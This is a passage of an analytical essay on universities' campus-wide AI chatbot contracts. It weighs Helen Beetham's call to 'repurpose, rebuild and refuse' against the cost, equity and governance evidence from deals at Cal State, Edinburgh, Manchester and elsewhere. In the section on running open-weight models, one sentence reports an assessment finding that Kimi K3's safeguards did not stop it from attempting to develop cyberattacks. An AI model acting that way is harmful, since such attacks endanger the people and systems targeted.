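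"There is no question of any interference with academic freedom," a University of Manchester spokesperson said in Mancunian Matters' *Students question cost of 'free' AI technology*, comparing Copilot to the other software the university provides. Nobody has produced evidence that the Microsoft deal has silenced anyone or altered anyone's research. But the comparison is a weaker answer to Beetham's objection about checking, because ordinary office software doesn't summarise the literature for a scholar who hasn't read it.

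Beetham's charge that universities are complicit, including in the AI industry's "military correlatives", doesn't depend on censorship. The signatories of the Edinburgh letter objected more specifically to OpenAI's agreement to let the US military use its tools in classified systems, and said the company did not fit the university's own AI and procurement principles. OpenAI called the letter's claims misleading. Edinburgh defended its platforms as secure and economical and said it would discuss the concerns with those who wrote the letter. One signatory, a postdoctoral researcher, criticised the deal in the press, so dissent was clearly possible there. The letter is not evidence of how many others kept quiet out of fear.

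Even people who are free to object may not be heard. By April 2026, the petition against Cal State's contract had more than 3,300 signatures, over half of them from the system's own students, faculty and staff. Ed Clark, the system's chief information officer, replied that the petition didn't reflect overall sentiment and that the survey showed strong support for AI (WYSU, 2026). But the survey asked about AI generally, and a student who has found AI helpful may still think the contract is a waste of money. Many respondents also wanted more say in AI policy, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State students widely use AI but they mistrust the results* (2026). Clark had better evidence from an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff, which unanimously recommended renewing the contract.

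### Equal access to what?

Manchester's spokesperson said the Microsoft deal would give every student the chance to learn to use Copilot, "not just those who can afford to access it privately". This is a serious argument, because a student who can pay for a better model may get better help than one who can't, and the university can remove that advantage.

In Cal State's survey, regular use of AI varied by no more than five percentage points between racial and ethnic groups, and was nearly the same for students whose parents had not been to university as for others. The licence probably doesn't explain these small differences, since few students used institutional accounts. Free chatbots may already have made basic access fairly equal. However, the survey summary doesn't compare the quality of the models that richer and poorer students used, the inequality a licence would be most likely to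 reduce.

Beetham also told Pondering AI she fears that education could become even more of a two-tier system, in which people who can pay get skilled teachers and limited technology while everyone else gets an app. She sees this happening in health care, where doctors don't want a robot to look after their own elderly parents. The sales pitch is that the software is always available, while teachers and nurses aren't. In 2022, she and her co-authors had similarly warned that only well-resourced universities might be able to afford to protect privacy.

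The deals only partly fit her warning. Oxford's students, who are in the richer tier, have ChatGPT Edu as well as tutorials. Cancelling a licence also wouldn't do much to move poorer students into that tier. If a lecturer cost $100,000 a year, the $13 million that Cal State pays OpenAI would pay for 130 of them, or one for every 3,600 students.

Her warning is more persuasive about what universities might do next. Manchester says AI can never replace the mix of people students learn from. A university that believes this should be able to show that its students see their teachers at least as often some years after the roll-out as they did before it. If class sizes rise while managers cite the chatbot as student support, equal access to software will have helped hide the inequality that Beetham fears.

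## What does she want universities to do instead, and could they?

Beetham summed up her answer as "repurpose, rebuild and refuse" in a keynote at OER25, the 2025 British open education conference. According to *When speaking truth is not enough*, a summary of the talk by the organisers, ALT, she wants educators to stop looking for common ground between the AI industry and open, just and equitable education. Her May 2025 essay on the right to education lists what each response involves. Universities could do much of this without cancelling any contracts.

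Repurposing means using AI for ends that the industry did not choose. Beetham wants small models that use open data, belong to the public or a community, and meet a local need. A model of a minority language, trained on texts that its speakers control, would fit her description. She also wants lessons that show students where AI fails or produces made-up information, and independent research into how it affects learners over many years.

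To rebuild, universities would protect their collections and teaching from generated material. Librarians and archivists would learn to keep out AI companies' crawlers and would hold valuable items in offline digital stores. Students would spend some of their time on work that no data system records, such as making things, debating and writing in class. But readers in other countries could not use an offline archive, which makes it awkward to recommend to an open education movement.

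Under "refuse", Beetham lists systems that may be harmful or unjust, the collection of data that could feed them, and changes to working practices that would leave staff overworked or less skilled. She also rejects all partnerships with the AI industry and investments in it, whether personal or organisational. She doesn't say whether an ordinary software licence counts as a partnership, but the rest of the list would probably rule out a campus-wide ChatGPT contract.

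In *After Expertise*, Beetham adds that universities should regulate AI to protect the well-being of staff and students rather than "integrity", which in practice means catching cheats. Illingworth says in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, a paper for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), that British universities are mostly doing the reverse. After closely reading 19 of 96 policies, he argues that most work as systems of detection and discipline, although a keyword count of all 96 suggested that 86% were mainly about education.

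Beetham also wants a new contract with students that values the process of learning over the finished product. Lecturers would respond to ideas while students were still developing them, and their workloads would have to allow time for this. This change is probably the most expensive of her proposals, and she doesn't estimate its cost.

### Do universities have the engineers?

Beetham thinks universities could do interesting work with small and medium-sized models without partnering with the companies that make foundation models. "We have the resources," she told Pondering AI. Universities had the most innovative AI laboratories until about 2014, she said, and although many researchers have since left for industry, "the brain is not completely drained". She also thinks universities have the public standing to insist on other ways of producing knowledge.

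A chart in one of her own posts is evidence against this. It shows that universities had almost completely withdrawn from building AI systems, and Downes (2025), a Canadian specialist in online learning, thought it was the most noteworthy thing in the post. But Beetham is asking universities only to run or adapt existing models, which takes far less money and expertise than training a leading one.

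The University of Edinburgh already does some of it. Its digital services unit, EDINA, built a platform called ELM that gives staff and students a choice of commercial models and open-weight models running on the university's own servers. EDINA (2026) reported more than 23,000 active users in May. In June, *The ELM® Platform* (Killough, Pohorecki and Modi, 2026) reported that more than 85 other institutions were interested in ELM or trying it out. Killough is EDINA's sales and marketing manager, and the slides contain a promise of "zero data leak risk", which nobody can honestly make for any system. Still, ELM is good evidence that a university can build the software its staff and students use to reach AI models.

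Edinburgh is not a typical university, though. It has been a centre of AI research for decades, and EDINA has been running digital services for 30 years. A small university with an overstretched IT department would probably have to rent a platform like ELM.

### Deciding whether to renew

Beetham's argument implies that staff and students should have a say before a university renews a chatbot contract, although she has not published a checklist for that decision. She holds institutions responsible for the ethics of the systems they provide and wants them to negotiate with students. The University of California announced a systemwide agreement with OpenAI in November 2026, and LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that faculty considered it "unwise".

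A university should also ask what the first contract achieved. She calls for independent research, which means the supplier should not pay for the study or run it. That would rule out relying on LSE's joint research with Anthropic. Usage figures would not be enough either, because they cannot show whether anyone learned more. Cal State did not meet this standard when it renewed its contract. QS's *University AI contracts are renewing* notes that there was no published evaluation of whether the first contract had prepared students for work.

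Three British universities have recently decided to leave Turnitin, the supplier that Beetham criticised in 2023. Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*, reports that Southampton and Newcastle were worried about students' work being used for AI. Turnitin says it trains a classifier to spot AI writing and does not train a generative model. Westminster instead thought the plagiarism checker was losing its value. Newcastle's education committee made the university's decision, and the service is being withdrawn in stages during the 2026–27 academic year.

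A chatbot could be harder to give up, especially once staff have connected it to other university systems. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, recommends that universities control a layer that holds their rules for identity, privacy and data access, and run interchangeable models beneath it. The University of New South Wales is developing an environment with several models alongside its large ChatGPT deployment. A university without such an environment could at least move a few of its custom assistants to another model before renewing, to find out how much work switching would take.

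Beetham wants universities to invest in teaching, and how much teaching the AI money could buy varies widely between deals. Kent's contract with OpenAI is worth about £3.26 million before VAT, according to the official notice, University of Kent's *AI platform for use by Staff and Students*. If a lecturer costs £65,000 a year, including pension and taxes, that would pay for 50 lecturers for one year, or about 17 for three. The University of California's deal costs $1.2 million a year, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). At $100,000 each, that would pay for 12 lecturers across ten campuses.

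If $1.2 million is the whole price, the university is paying about $4 a year for each of its roughly 300,000 students, while Cal State pays about $28. At $4 a student, the savings from cancelling the licence would do almost nothing for teaching, so objections to renewing it would have to be about something other than money. Cal State has a good reason to ask OpenAI for a lower price.

### The Edinburgh letter

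In March 2026, as the University of Edinburgh's contract with OpenAI was coming to an end, staff wrote to the university's leaders arguing that the company failed to meet the university's own AI and procurement principles. They did not base their case on cost. Times Higher Education reported that the letter cited OpenAI's military work, court cases over deaths and other harm, data breaches, biased answers, a poor record on transparency and the low pay of content moderators.

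Some of these objections are better tests of a supplier than others. A pending court case is an unproven allegation, and a claim that one company has had more breaches than its rivals needs a fair count. Some of the university's standards are too broad to settle the dispute. The University of Edinburgh's *Annual Procurement Report 2024-25* (2025) promises "the highest standards of governance, assurance and commercial rigour", which both sides could claim to be defending.

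The environmental objection is easier to check. University policy says suppliers should have targets and action plans for reducing their carbon emissions. A supplier that uses a lot of energy would still comply as long as it had these. Universities may need to press for the information. One of the people urging them to do so says in Times Higher Education's *Universities 'should demand emissions data' from AI firms* that the sector's collective purchasing power is "not insubstantial".

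On the questions Beetham's argument implies, Edinburgh does fairly well on how easy it is to leave a supplier, since people who use ELM can switch to another company's model without learning a new system. Its published evidence is weaker, because it is mostly figures on users and awards. As for who decides, the university said its governance groups would consider the letter.

By May the letter had 500 signatories. EDINA said it had begun talks with the signatories and was expanding its locally hosted models, including Meta's Llama, as alternatives to commercial ones. The University of Edinburgh's *News and Updates* later reported, apparently in autumn 2026, that ELM's spending with outside providers had roughly halved since August, even though thousands of new users had joined. The university has not said in these updates whether it renewed the OpenAI contract.

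The signatories may have got some of what they wanted, but it is hard to know how much they influenced this. EDINA was already trying to control rising costs, and its staff advise users that newer, cheaper models often work as well as expensive ones. Some of the saving may therefore have come from people choosing cheaper commercial models. The figure also excludes what Edinburgh spends on its own servers and engineers.

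Staff elsewhere may struggle to copy the letter, because Illingworth found that two in five British universities have no AI policy that a student or parent can easily find online. HEPI has also published *A partnership accountability framework for a more resilient higher education sector* (Stott, 2026), but it concerns franchised courses and similar arrangements. Stott, a former head of the Quality Assurance Agency, wants clearer and more consistent accountability for these partnerships before regulators or financial trouble impose it. That would be sensible for AI suppliers too, though she doesn't argue this.

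### Running the models themselves

A university that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep its data in-house and avoid depending on one company's chatbot. Swift estimates that these models are three to six months behind the best closed ones, which is a small loss for most teaching. The gap would matter more to a researcher who needs the strongest available model for a difficult proof or a large program.

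Open-weight models satisfy fewer of Beetham's demands than they seem to. Llama comes from Meta, one of the largest companies in the industry she wants universities to refuse, and its downloadable weights don't reveal all the data used to train it. A university that runs an open-weight model also takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. Swift mentions that a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. He still advises universities to have an open-weight model vetted and ready to run.

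Universities that cannot manage this alone could do it together. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Schneider proposes a non-profit that its member universities would own and govern. It would only run models that are already trained, which is called inference, and so avoid the enormous cost of training one. It would start on rented servers, add capacity as usage grew, and might later buy its own. Each campus could choose its models and instruct them to teach step by step. The closest precedent Schneider gives is OCLC, a library cooperative, although he thinks its governance needs much improvement.

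The costs are uncertain. Schneider estimates a price per user at or below that of recent university deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he generated his financial models with AI tools and says he cannot fully stand behind them. A new cooperative would find it very hard to match the University of California's price of $4 per student. Schneider also acknowledges that campus IT staff are already overextended, and that the cooperative could be liable if a model gave a student dangerous advice. His strictest remedy, approving each use in advance, would make the service safer but much less attractive than an ordinary chatbot.

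Students can still use the ordinary chatbot. At the University of Colorado Boulder, where Schneider teaches, more than 28,000 people had opened ChatGPT accounts with their university email addresses before the university signed with OpenAI, according to Bucket List Community News. Beetham accepts that students will use these systems in their own spaces. She compares AI to social media, where she says universities created their own safer spaces without expecting students to give up the commercial platforms. On that view, a university's own service could be worthwhile even if most students preferred ChatGPT, but its cost would be harder to justify.

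British universities have so far cooperated more on buying software than on building it. NWUPC's *Jisc and UKUPC collaboration on software procurement* describes plans to coordinate purchases in response to rising prices and growing dependence on a few suppliers. In October, Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026) reported on a sector-wide call for openness about prices and governance. Wonkhe's *Jisc explains procuring AI the sensible way* (2026) described Jisc's advice as treating AI like any other purchase. Yet D3 Tenders, which tracks public contracts, lists a $7.56 million award from Jisc to OpenAI, beginning in October 2026, for a sector-wide pilot. Jisc made the award without a competition. Buying together gives universities more bargaining power, but they lose some of it if they choose the supplier before negotiating.

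### Manchester slows down

The University of Manchester had planned to give everyone Copilot by the summer of 2026, but introduced it to staff in stages and delayed access for students. In June, the university's *Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout* (2026) promised a summer study called "Test, Learn and Adapt" and consultation with a student advisory group. In July, the programme's director said that all staff now had access and students would follow in the new academic year, according to Times Higher Education's *Caution urged over blanket roll-out of AI to staff and students* (2026).

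The delay gave Manchester a chance to learn from the staff roll-out, and Beetham would presumably welcome the consultation. But the university had already agreed the deal for everyone. It designed the study to find the best way to introduce Copilot to students, so the research was unlikely to show that they shouldn't have it. The advisory group's first job was to help with "communications resources and engagement approaches", rather than to vote on the contract.

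Liverpool has been more cautious, running a trial of Copilot until November 2026 without first promising it to everyone. This fits Beetham's argument better, because bad results can still change the university's decision about whether to adopt it. Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta, a professor at University College London, told Times Higher Education that giving a tool to a whole institution implies that everybody should use it, whether or not it helps in their subject.

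### Working from inside

Mark Carrigan, a sociologist at Manchester, calls Beetham's essay excellent in *An agenda for repurposing AI in higher education*, but he reproduces only her suggestions for repurposing AI, not those for refusing it. In *Ten propositions about generative AI in higher education*, he argues that AI is already a routine part of academic life, so universities should steer its use and direct their criticism towards "mitigation, not refusal", though individuals may still choose not to use it. He also warns that staff are exhausted and have very little capacity for new projects, which is as much a problem for Beetham's alternatives as for the companies' products.

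Carrigan doesn't support campus-wide licences. Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, wants every undergraduate to have access to AI tools. Carrigan (2026), in *Buying enterprise AI is not a magic wand*, doubts that cost prevents any student from trying AI. He says the real difference is between free and paid access, and that removing it could overwhelm IT budgets if prices rise. He fears that universities will buy a product to avoid the harder work of changing how they teach.

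Carrigan and Beetham agree that it is dangerous to buy a chatbot instead of investing in teaching, but they disagree about whether universities should deal with the AI industry at all. Carrigan's advice is easier to follow for a lecturer whose university has already signed. The lecturer cannot cancel the contract but can set a task that makes the chatbot invent a source, then have the class work out how to detect the invention.
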